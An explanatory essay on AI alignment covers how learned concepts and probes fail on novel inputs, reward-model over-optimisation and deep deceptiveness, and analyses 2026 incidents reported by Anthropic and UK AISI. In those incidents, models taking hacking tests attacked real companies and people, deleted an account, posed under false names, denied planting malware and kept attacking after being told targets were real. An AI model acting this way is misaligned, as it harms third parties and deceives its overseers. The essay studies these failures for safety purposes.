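*Value generalisation 2* (2026), a later essay on the same research programme, explains why extending a moral concept is harder than extending a scientific one. A mistaken theory of gases will eventually conflict with a measurement, but no measurement can show that someone has extended a moral concept in the wrong direction. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* considers whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral practice to that question, but people can still care a great deal about how it is done, because they want it done by their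 own way of reasoning, which they cannot fully describe. Different people may also reason differently, which Carlsmith treats as a version of the familiar question of whose wishes AI should follow.

In the meantime, the feature either fires or does not. If an alarm depends on it, the feature decides in practice how a case is treated before anyone has discussed it. Test sets that leave out borderline conversations, as McKenzie and colleagues' did, also hide the problem.

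**Humans can't understand the case well enough to apply their own concept.** Carlsmith imagines a superintelligence working out whether some interaction involving a million bots and a very complex data structure counts as manipulation. It may be unable to explain the situation to any human, whereas the Harvard committee understood the patients' condition. There could still be an answer that people would agree on if they somehow understood everything, but nobody can supply it for a test.

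A reader of a post that Armstrong wrote with Gorman asked how model splintering differs from underspecification, the problem that many different predictors can fit the same training data. There is probably little difference when people know the correct label for a new input. For example, Li and colleagues' bracket models were underspecified, but each unfamiliar string still had a correct classification. Splintering also covers inputs for which the meaning of the human word doesn't determine a correct label.

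### Why manipulation is such a concept

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. People plausibly care a lot, on reflection, about whether others are manipulating them, and Carlsmith thinks a future in which AIs systematically manipulate humanity would be an existential catastrophe. But people do not understand the concept well. Direct brainwashing obviously counts as manipulation, though it is much less clear whether emotional rhetoric does.

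This vagueness does limited damage today because humans are not very good at predicting each other. Parents, teachers and advertisers have some power to foresee and steer what other people do, and the rules people have worked out about fair and unfair influence fit that range of power. Carlsmith expects highly capable AIs to exceed it quickly and by a wide margin. An AI that can foresee how a person will react to each of a thousand possible sentences still has to pick one. Even an AI that sincerely wanted to avoid manipulation would face this problem constantly. Neither of the two possible readings of the "manipulating the user" feature is enough to determine which sentence is acceptable in every such case.

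One might hope that the AI could ask. Carlsmith gives three reasons why it often could not:

- The case may be too complicated for humans to understand.
- There may be no time, or no other practical way to get an answer.
- Explaining the case may itself raise the question of manipulation. If the AI can tell that one way of putting the question will get a yes and another will get a no, it is choosing the answer when it chooses the wording.

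The third reason is the most troubling, because giving people more time or better explanations does not remove it. *Value generalisation 2* gives a small demonstration of how much wording can affect an AI's judgement. According to an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken as a counterexample. The essay describes the scene to Claude Fable 5 without mentioning a chicken, saying instead that Diogenes is gripping a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he is too stupid to be human. The model concluded that the fellow was clearly human. A commenter points out that the model had only a few words to go on, whereas an onlooker would have seen the bird. But people who rely on an AI's summary of something they can't inspect would also have only words to go on.

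The AI may still have the relevant knowledge. Carlsmith distinguishes being able to extend concepts as humans would on reflection from being disposed to do so. He thinks sufficiently advanced AIs will probably gain the ability anyway, so he worries more about the disposition. If this is right, such a model could contain a good representation of what people would call manipulation if they thought it through. A probe trained on flattery and threats might still detect something else, just as a reporter trained on simple vaults might be a human simulator.

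One reader commenting on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* thinks it is too optimistic about AI capability. AIs might overtake humans in most fields while their philosophy remained weak or distorted, and by then it could be too late to stop. The reader also doubts that human judgements of philosophical work would stay reliable if an AI were optimising for approval. Carlsmith partly agrees. Philosophy gives even less feedback than forecasting, where people can check old predictions, and early systems may need special training in philosophy if developers want to rely on them for safety research.

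### How many concepts would split, and how fast

Carlsmith expects AI to change the world in many ways and to require people to extend many of their concepts, but the essay does not estimate how many concepts or how quickly. Both matter because societies do eventually settle some of these questions. The model law of 1981 came 13 years after the Harvard report, and it settled only what doctors may do.

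A simple relation from the theory of queues shows what happens when the pace changes. If new splits arrive at an average rate of λ per year, and each takes τ years to settle, the average number of unsettled ones is

N = λτ

If technology splits one important concept every five years and each takes 13 years to settle, about 2.6 are unsettled at any time. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast while laws and customs changed at their old speed, the number would be 26. If AI also helped people settle such questions ten times as fast, it would be 2.6 again. So faster invention adds unsettled concepts only to the extent that invention speeds up more than deliberation does. This calculation counts all splits equally, although most would probably be closer to the repainted car than to the living toys.

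New kinds of influence that might count as manipulation depend less on the general pace of change. AI would only need to get better at predicting people, and each improvement would bring new cases in ordinary conversations. An assistant that predicted everyone it talked to far better than a human could would produce these cases so often that random tests would find plenty of them. Testers would still struggle to decide which ones were manipulation.

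All this assumes that AI will become that good at prediction. Carlsmith argues that it will from the nature of superintelligence, without measuring it. Another reader of the essay objects that a world where the manipulation example is an actual problem would already be "absurdly dangerous", and asks whether Carlsmith would prefer to pause AI development if that were possible.

### When unsettled cases matter less

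Carlsmith also thinks people can make too much of philosophy in AI safety, and several of the reasons apply directly to concept labels.

Unclear cases are often less important because they are unclear. Someone who values life might wonder whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, and there may be no answer. Even if the pattern counts as alive, it lacks much of what makes an animal or a person valuable. For such cases, the stakes fall as the chance of divergence rises, so the covariance in the formula for expected harm is negative, whereas the argument about rare inputs requires it to be positive.

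The ventilator patients are a counterexample to Carlsmith's point. They were as unclear a case of death as doctors had ever seen, and the answer decided whether a surgeon who took a patient's heart to save someone else was killing the patient. In Virginia in May 1968, surgeons took the heart and kidneys of a Black man named Bruce Tucker without his family's consent, about 20 hours after he had arrived at the hospital. The family sued for wrongful death and lost in 1972, on the grounds that the state of his brain meant he was already dead. Clinton explains that dying is gradual but a person's rights change at a single moment, so the legal answer has to be yes or no. An alarm with a threshold also turns a matter of degree into a yes or no. Carlsmith's point therefore holds best where people can respond by degrees, and is weaker wherever an institution or a safeguard acts on a yes or a no.

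It doesn't take sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone, copy itself out of a company's computers or lie about its motives. Carlsmith thinks this kind of rogue behaviour generally has much higher stakes than other failures, because it can end in an irreversible catastrophe. This is a strong reply to the idea that developers must settle what every word means before they can prevent a disaster. But a clear concept doesn't guarantee a good label. "Collapsed lung" was a clear concept, yet the classifier detected chest tubes instead. A label such as "planning to escape" can likewise fail on a real opportunity to escape, even though everyone would agree afterwards on what had happened.

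A model's concept doesn't have to match the human one exactly. Carlsmith imagines an AI guided by "schmonesty", which overlaps heavily with honesty and differs from it only in odd cases. Such an AI could still be honest enough where it matters. Carlsmith's earlier essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares this with image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would make but are reliable enough for practical use, even on unfamiliar pictures. The comparison is least reassuring for manipulation, and Carlsmith concedes that the overlap has to be much closer when a case is subtle and the stakes are existential.

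Finally, people often make philosophical mistakes, such as misjudging whether a remark was dishonest, and they can correct many of them. Some of these mistakes do serious harm, but they are existential only if they permanently put humanity on the wrong path. Christiano's low-stakes setting rests on a similar idea. However, early decisions about settling space or governing the world after advanced AI might be hard to reverse, and Carlsmith suggests leaving the subtlest of these questions until trustworthy AIs can help.

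We can't wait that long to address manipulation, because researchers will be talking every day to the AIs they use to work on these questions. Manipulation can also undermine developers' efforts to correct an AI. If the assistant chose its words well enough, the woman who sold her mother's house is happy with the sale. When the developer asks her for feedback, she rates the conversation highly, and it goes into the training data as an example of good advice.

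## How optimisation seeks out the cases where concept and label differ

The assistant in the house-sale example compares many things it could say and uses whichever should work best. Such a search can lead an AI straight to the inputs where a label is wrong, even if the world stays the same. Hard cases for the word "dead", by contrast, arose when ventilators came into use, without anybody looking for them.

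### Choosing the best of many plans

Suppose an AI rates plans by how strongly a feature labelled "safe and useful" responds to them. One plan in 1,000 is misrated, meaning that it is bad but has a higher rating than any sound plan. If the AI picks a plan at random, it gets a misrated one 0.1% of the time. If it rates N plans and picks the top one, it gets a misrated plan whenever the N plans include at least one. With δ for the share of misrated plans, the chance of this is

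1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ

| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan is misrated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

The label is right about 99.9% of plans in every row, so its tested agreement gives no hint of which row applies.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one misrated plan doesn't make another more likely. Real errors probably cluster. If the 1,000 plans were all small variations on one idea, the label might be right for all of them or wrong for all of them, and the chance that any was misrated would stay at 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that a misrated plan is rated above every sound one, since otherwise the AI wouldn't pick it and the error would do no damage.

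*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines when the second assumption holds for reward models, which developers train on human judgements and use to score a language model's answers. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. With N = 64, this answer comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. A fault in that 1% can therefore greatly affect the returned answers while hardly changing an average over all answers. Gui and colleagues prove that if a fault affects only the top share δ of scores, the average harm is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ times the gap between the best and worst possible answers.

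How close a real score comes to that limit depends on how common very large errors are. If errors follow a bell curve that is the same for good and bad answers, a very high score remains a good sign of quality, and more selection keeps helping. If large errors are much more common than that, a very high score is mostly due to error, and the chosen answer is no better than average. It can be worse than average if bad answers have the most variable scores.

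Gui and colleagues also tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than the average answer. One reward model did best when choosing between two answers, and its choices were correct about 6 percentage points less often when it chose among 32. Three others lowered correctness even when choosing between two.

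These failures were rare, and how well each reward model ranked answers overall predicted them almost as well as a measure of its top scores did. That is some evidence that ordinary tests can detect the problem. But choosing among 32 answers can reveal only fairly common faults. A fault that appears in one answer in 1,000 would decide about 3% of such choices, even if the faulty answer always won.

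### Improvement first, then decline

Moderate optimisation of a faulty score often works, which can hide the fault. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, where the score is 60% true acceptability and 40% something irrelevant. For illustration, suppose the irrelevant part gives full marks to the rare answer and none to the other two.

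| Answer | Original frequency | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Developers commonly train a model to earn a high score while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. The best model under such a penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original frequency) × exp(score / λ)

where a smaller λ means a weaker penalty and so stronger optimisation. The average acceptability starts at 0.74. At λ = 0.1 it rises to 0.82, because answer A displaces answer B. At λ = 0.02 the model gives answer C 86% of the time, and the average falls to 0.47. A developer who stopped at the first setting would conclude that the score worked.

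Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in language models in 2023. They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much of this movement a learned score can support. If M is the number of human comparisons used to train the score and K is the KL divergence, they find that the gain in true quality grows roughly as

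√(min(log M, K))

Once K passes log M, further optimisation does not help or does harm. Developers would have to square the number of comparisons to double the amount of useful optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges, and it fitted their results closely.

Choosing the best of n answers gives a KL divergence from the original model of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this selection can return only answers the original model sometimes gives, so its chance of finding a rare flaw in the score depends on how often the model's answers expose that flaw and how many answers it writes.

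### What a low test error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when a good test score guarantees a good result. An AI in situation s takes action a, and R(s, a) is the true reward, meaning how good the action really is. Developers can't write R down, so they train a reward model R̂ on examples from a distribution D. The test error is the average difference between the two, as a share of the range of R:

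E_D[ |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| ] / range(R) ≤ ε

Developers then train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to earn as much reward as possible according to R̂. If J(π) is the total true reward that a policy π earns, its regret is

Reg(π) = (J_best − J(π)) / (J_best − J_worst)

which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. An error-regret mismatch occurs when R̂ has a low test error but the policy that is best according to R̂ has a large regret. Fluri and colleagues call D safe for a given ε and a regret limit L if no such mismatch is possible, whichever R̂ the training produces.

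Their positive theorem is that if D gives every action in every situation some chance of appearing, there is always an ε small enough to make D safe. As the error shrinks towards zero, R̂ has to approach R everywhere, and eventually the two have the same best policies. The catch is how small ε has to be. Take the simplest case, an AI that faces one situation and makes one choice. The paper's sufficient condition then becomes approximately

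ε < (L / √2) × (frequency of the rarest action in D)

If the rarest action makes up one in a million examples and the developers will accept a regret of 0.1, the average error has to be below about 0.00000007 of the reward range. The developers can't loosen this requirement by much, because the general bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible one. Rare inputs weaken this guarantee for the same reason they weakened the frequency-ratio bound.

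In the negative theorem, ε is fixed first. If some policy has a regret of at least L and its actions make up less than a share ε of D, then D is unsafe. A reward model R̂ can then equal R everywhere except on those actions, and give them the highest reward. Its test error stays below ε because the actions are rare in the data, but the bad policy is the best one under R̂.

In some cases every choice of D is unsafe. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them ever take the same action in the same situation, D cannot cover them all well. With ε = 0.01, 100 such policies are enough. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many languages and styles, and at least one style will be rare in the training data. The reward model may overrate harmful answers in that style without a noticeable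 rise in its test error.

These worst-case results show that a bad reward model with low error can exist, but they don't establish how likely training is to produce one. Fluri notes that deep learning usually does better than the worst case and calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use.

### What a penalty for unusual behaviour fixes

Penalties like the one in the three-answer example are called regularisation. They keep the trained policy close to a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. Fluri and colleagues prove that if D covers every action and the test error is small enough, the trained policy will have lower regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already the best one under the penalty.

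Even with the penalty, some data distributions are still unsafe for any fixed test error. The penalty only means that bad actions must be rarer in the data for a mismatch to be possible. With the KL penalty that developers use for language models, a mismatch is possible if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference model is very unlikely to give. This is probably true of most language models, since they give almost every possible answer a tiny probability.

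The formula from the three-answer example shows why the penalty offers limited protection. An answer that was originally a million times rarer than another becomes the more likely of the two if its score is higher by more than λ × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8λ. For an answer a billion times rarer, the margin is about 20.7λ. This extra factor of 1,000 raises the margin by only half, but it makes random tests 1,000 times less likely to find the error in the answer's score.

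Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the effect of optimising a reward model under a KL penalty depends on how common its large errors are. If large errors are rare enough and unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty leads to ever better results. If they are common enough, some policies can earn an enormous score while staying very close to the reference model and doing no more good than it does. These policies behave normally most of the time but occasionally give an answer with a hugely inflated score. In the two reward models tested, large errors mostly seemed rare enough for the first case, but Kwa et al. doubt that errors in practice are unrelated to quality, which that case also requires.

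### From reward models to concept labels

Developers train both probes and reward models on a finite set of labelled examples to score inputs. If they train an AI to maximise a probe's score, the same kind of mismatch can occur, but the theorems don't carry over unchanged.

In the negative theorem, the learned score can be right everywhere except on one rare set of actions. A simple probe draws a single boundary through the model's activations, and that boundary usually can't isolate one rare set. This rules out some of the worst cases, but the boundary can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that their probes classified almost all unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless. Training can also change the activations that the probe reads, whereas a separate reward model reads only the finished text. Many labels serve as alarms, and although nobody maximises an alarm's score, a plan that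 sets off no alarm has an advantage over one that does.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) optimised a model directly against probes. They trained probes to detect whether Google's Gemma-3-12B had properly withdrawn or corrected a false statement, then trained the model to score highly on those probes. The probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, which the training could not change. The full system reduced false statements by 58%, as measured by a stronger model with web search. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the model making fewer false statements initially. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it.

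The success rate was still rising when the probes chose the best of 256 corrections, with no sign of the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than fooling the probes, and warn that more optimisation might change this. If one correction in 10,000 fooled the probes and always got the top score, such corrections would be chosen in only about 2.5% of selections from 256, so the experiment, though good evidence about common faults, is weak evidence about rare ones.

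### When training removes only the recognisable form

Soares describes a related problem for developers who hope to train an AI never to have deceptive thoughts, and calls it deep deceptiveness. Suppose they use a detector to train the AI until it no longer has thoughts that look deceptive. If deceiving its operators would help the AI reach its goal, that is still true after the training, and an AI that is good at solving problems is good at discovering and using such facts.

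Soares argues that the AI may then reach the same result through a different kind of reasoning. General habits of thought, such as breaking a problem into parts, are useful in almost every task, and none of them is deceptive. A new combination of them could still lead the AI to act in a way that misleads people, even if no single step resembles what the detector learned to find. Developers could not train these habits away without making the AI much less capable.

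In this argument, "deceptive thought" is a concept label, and the training favours whatever reasoning the label misses. Early success would be weak evidence that the training had worked, because a less capable AI has fewer ways of reaching the same conclusion. Soares sees two ways to avoid this problem. Developers could build an AI whose goals deception would not in fact serve, or they could understand its reasoning well enough to notice when it combines thoughts in a dangerous new way.

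Soares bases the argument on a story about a future AI, whose details he calls unlikely, and offers no measurements. The argument also assumes the AI has goals that deception would advance. Prasad and colleagues' results suggest that training against a probe can produce honest behaviour when that behaviour is easy to learn. A researcher at ARC replied that many developers plan to train an AI to report its reasoning faithfully rather than only punish deception. Soares expects the same difficulty with this approach, because an AI may learn to give good reports only in the kinds of cases the training covered.

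### The fragility of value

The most pessimistic version of the optimisation argument concerns the AI's own goals. According to the fragility of value thesis, a very capable AI that optimises the long-term future for slightly wrong values will produce a world that is almost worthless to humans. The wrong values may rank familiar outcomes the same way as the right ones, but an AI that optimises to an extreme searches through far more outcomes, including many that the two sets of values rank differently.

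Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turn this into a theorem about goals that judge an AI only by outcomes. In one of their examples, an AI manages the software of an energy grid and has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger them, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. Developers can forbid this once they have thought of it, but there are too many possible failures to list. The theorem gives the least information about human preferences, in bits, that a goal must contain to be safe for a very capable AI:

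I ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ v)

- p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the most achievable outcome.
- V is the level of value below which a result counts as catastrophic.
- v is slightly more than the value an AI would produce on average by maximising an arbitrary goal.
- D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v.

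If V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the goal must contain about 2.3 billion bits. That is about 290 megabytes, much less than the text developers use to train a language model. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far larger, since describing even one acceptable outcome might take terabytes. But they assume that knowing one outcome's value doesn't help predict another's. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but still treat the groups as unrelated. Human preferences have much more structure than that, so a safe goal may need less information than the theorem implies.

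They also prove that a goal containing very little information can do good if the AI optimises it only moderately. This agrees with the rise and fall in the three-answer example.

### Carlsmith's reply

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to disaster if an AI optimises them hard enough, although he has not seen a rigorous argument for it. He notes that the usual reasoning would also apply to small differences between people's values. His main reply is that developers need an AI that follows instructions and rejects options for going rogue, rather than one whose goals would be safe if it ran the world.

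How accurate a concept needs to be depends on how it is used. Carlsmith compares recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with producing the most cat-like image possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat is usually good enough for recognising one. Producing the most cat-like image involves searching for whatever scores highest under the concept, so even a small flaw can determine the result. The same contrast explains why image classifiers are useful even though people can construct adversarial images that fool them.

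Carlsmith thinks a rule about actions is more like the first task. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action available. Even an AI that did look for the most honest action, using a slightly wrong concept of honesty, would have no particular reason to seize power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal but doesn't make a single action more honest. Carlsmith knows of no argument that a slightly wrong rule against going rogue would fail as badly as a slightly wrong long-term goal, and would like to see someone attempt one.

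### Plans that slip just past a rule

The filter is safest when the plans it should block serve the AI's goal no better than other plans do. Suppose an AI has to make as much money as possible without committing fraud. One plan in ten is fraudulent, and the filter misses one fraudulent plan in 1,000 and never blocks an honest one, so it is wrong about one plan in 10,000. If fraud is no more profitable than honest business, the most profitable plan that passes the filter is fraudulent about 0.01% of the time.

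Now suppose that every fraudulent plan makes more money than any honest one. If the AI compares 10,000 plans, the chance that at least one fraudulent plan passes the filter is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%, and the AI will choose it. With 100,000 plans, the chance is more than 99.99%. The AI is searching for profit, not for plans that look honest, but the most profitable plans that pass are the ones the filter has misclassified, which makes them more like adversarial images than ordinary photographs.

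Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor" and considers it one of the two biggest difficulties in building an AI that stays under human control while pursuing ambitious goals. The other is giving a rule the right weight, since an AI will break a weak rule when the stakes are high, and a very strong rule can make the AI useless. In a footnote to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith concedes that small errors in a concept are dangerous when the concept has to restrain some other goal, but matter less if the AI pursues that goal only because it is following instructions. A faulty concept of following instructions might then also weaken its pursuit of the goal, making it less useful but not more dangerous.

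One reader of the essay doubts that training will produce such an AI. They expect current methods to direct an AI's main effort toward results and add the rules as an outer layer, leaving the rules in conflict with the pursuit of results.

The strictness of the threshold also matters. Kwa and colleagues consider an AI that chooses at random among all actions that score above a threshold. If large errors are common enough, raising the threshold eventually brings the result back to that of an average action, so choosing at random instead of maximising doesn't help when the threshold is very high. In the first example, one plan in 1,000 is misrated and outscores every sound plan. If half of all plans pass the threshold, one in 500 of those is misrated, but if only one plan in 500 passes, half of those that pass are misrated.

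Carlsmith's reply therefore works best for rules that most useful plans satisfy easily, and for AIs with few profitable ways to break them. Developers have some control over how many such ways an AI has. In the fraud example, if they kept the same filter but restricted the AI's access to accounts and contracts so that only one plan in 100 was fraudulent, the chance of a fraudulent choice among 10,000 plans would fall from 63% to about 10%.

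## Tests and real situations in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models attacked real companies and people over the open internet while taking tests of their hacking skills. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the incidents do not show a feature or probe failing. But the models were in an unfamiliar situation with real consequences, and researchers later replayed it with small changes to find out why the models had acted as they did. The explanation depends largely on whether the models used the word "simulation" as people do.

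### What the models did

Anthropic describes four incidents in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026). In each one, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret piece of data. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

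- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the target machine shut down automatically. It broke into an unrelated system nearby, and stopped after recognising a real company's name.
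- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It later took control of a third party's machine.

The four incidents involved seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The seven runs amount to one in 69 million transcripts, or about one in 1.3 million of those that showed signs of internet access.

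Such behaviour was far more common in a hacking challenge run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of those runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

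In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test. It invented people to vouch for the code and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the model denied it and used a second fake account to support the denial. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no real harm.

These inputs were novel in the sense used so far. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits, and its checks before release had not shown behaviour this severe. Cyber Daily reports that the institute's tasks also lacked an apparent solution, because of a configuration error, and that the institute thinks this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The error can't be the whole explanation, because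 some agents chose the harmful route even when they had instructions for the intended one, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*.

### Two explanations

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written.

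The July account is still one of two main explanations. Many of the websites in Mythos 5's training were fake, so it was usually right to treat them as fake. Its tasks in that training were exercises that could not hurt anyone outside. The misconfigured tests were also exercises, but they could hurt people outside. A model whose concept of "simulation" depended on its task being an exercise would apply the word to the real internet. Anthropic suspects that this kind of training may incline models to conclude that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

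Alternatively, the model may have represented its target as real and attacked anyway. In that case, its concept of "simulation" was accurate and its motives were at fault, so improving the concept would not have stopped it. A reliable feature for "this target is real" might still have helped, but only by alerting someone else.

The explanations predict different responses to strong evidence that the target was real. A model that had misapplied the concept should change what it does, while a model whose motives were at fault might change only what it writes. To test this, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, altered the evidence they saw, and recorded what they did next. When a replay ran for several steps, another model simulated the outside world.

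| Model | Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the target was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the planned route |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | 100% |
| Research model | Its reasoning begins by stating that the target is real | 0% |
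| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

"Went ahead" means something different for each model, so the percentages can be compared only within a model. For Opus 4.7, for example, it includes just reading the company's public pages.

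### Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test

The signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead as often as before. This favours the explanation based on motive.

The model could also recognise evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly judged only 1% of it that way. At one point it wrote that uploading to the real repository would be a real attack and not acceptable, then talked itself into being fairly confident that the internet was simulated. A model with a faulty concept of "simulation" should have made the same mistakes when it saw the evidence in isolation.

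However, a single plain statement that the host was live always stopped the planned upload, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do it instead. A model indifferent to whether its target was real would have had no reason to stop or to look for a simulation.

Neither explanation fits on its own, and Anthropic settles on something between them that it calls biased reasoning. The model interprets the evidence in whichever way lets it continue the task, and stops only when the evidence rules out that interpretation. Whether it calls a situation "simulated" in its reasoning then depends on what the task requires as well as on its surroundings. Researchers who tested the model's use of the word on isolated pieces of evidence would have found it quite good.

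The bias also showed when researchers questioned the model. In one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. Even if 5% had been a fair estimate, a model that made 20 such attacks would hit one real target on average. Its motives can therefore be at fault even if it sincerely thinks the target is probably fake.

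The timing of reminders also mattered. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. If it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in 40%. Anthropic suspects that a model's recent activity gives it a kind of momentum, which may also affect how it reads new evidence.

### The other three Anthropic incidents

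The research model's behaviour followed its stated conclusion much more closely. It used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It always backed off when researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never when they started it with a statement that the internet was simulated. It also abandoned the task in every replay where it had permission to give up and had just discovered that its original target was gone.

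This favours the first explanation, with two reservations. First, the model was also biased, since it read 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy read 66% of the same evidence that way. Second, the real company's name stopped the model in the original run, but only 5.5% of replays from that moment ended the same way. Forcing a sentence into the model's reasoning shows that its stated conclusions influence its actions, but ordinary evidence rarely led it to the right conclusion.

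The concept of "simulation" had little effect on the Opus 4.7 incident. When asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time, so further evidence that it was real made no difference. When asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. Its reasons were that it could reach the company from the exercise's network and that the names matched.

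In a properly built exercise, a model can reach only the systems it may attack, so every "reachable" system is also "authorised". The open connection let the model reach systems it was not authorised to attack. If the model's concept of "authorised" was tracking "reachable", this is the clearest case of a concept failing on a novel input, though it involves a different concept. Notices about permission had the effect this explanation predicts.

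The model understood permission better than it first showed. When researchers asked in a follow-up who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. The question was leading, and Anthropic found that phrasing can change the models' answers considerably. Still, the model almost never raised the issue unprompted, so recklessness probably also played a part.

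The evidence on the early Opus 4.6 is limited because Anthropic found that incident later and did not replay it. The model never described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning, but it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps. It tried to end the task eight times, which is evidence against a drive to attack. But it raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning steps. Either a mistaken belief about what belonged to the exercise or a lack of care would explain why it raised this so rarely.

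### The institute's replays

In October the institute published its own findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) and in a longer technical report by six of its researchers, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). For the technical report, the researchers restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model's history gets too long to keep, so a summary periodically replaces it. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, such as that the maintainer was a real human with no connection to the test. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, and separately asked the model what would happen if it attacked.

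After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still carried on with the attack in all 25 replays, though with a sample that small, its true rate of stopping could be as high as about 11%. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it carried on in three of 25 replays.

Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. But when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

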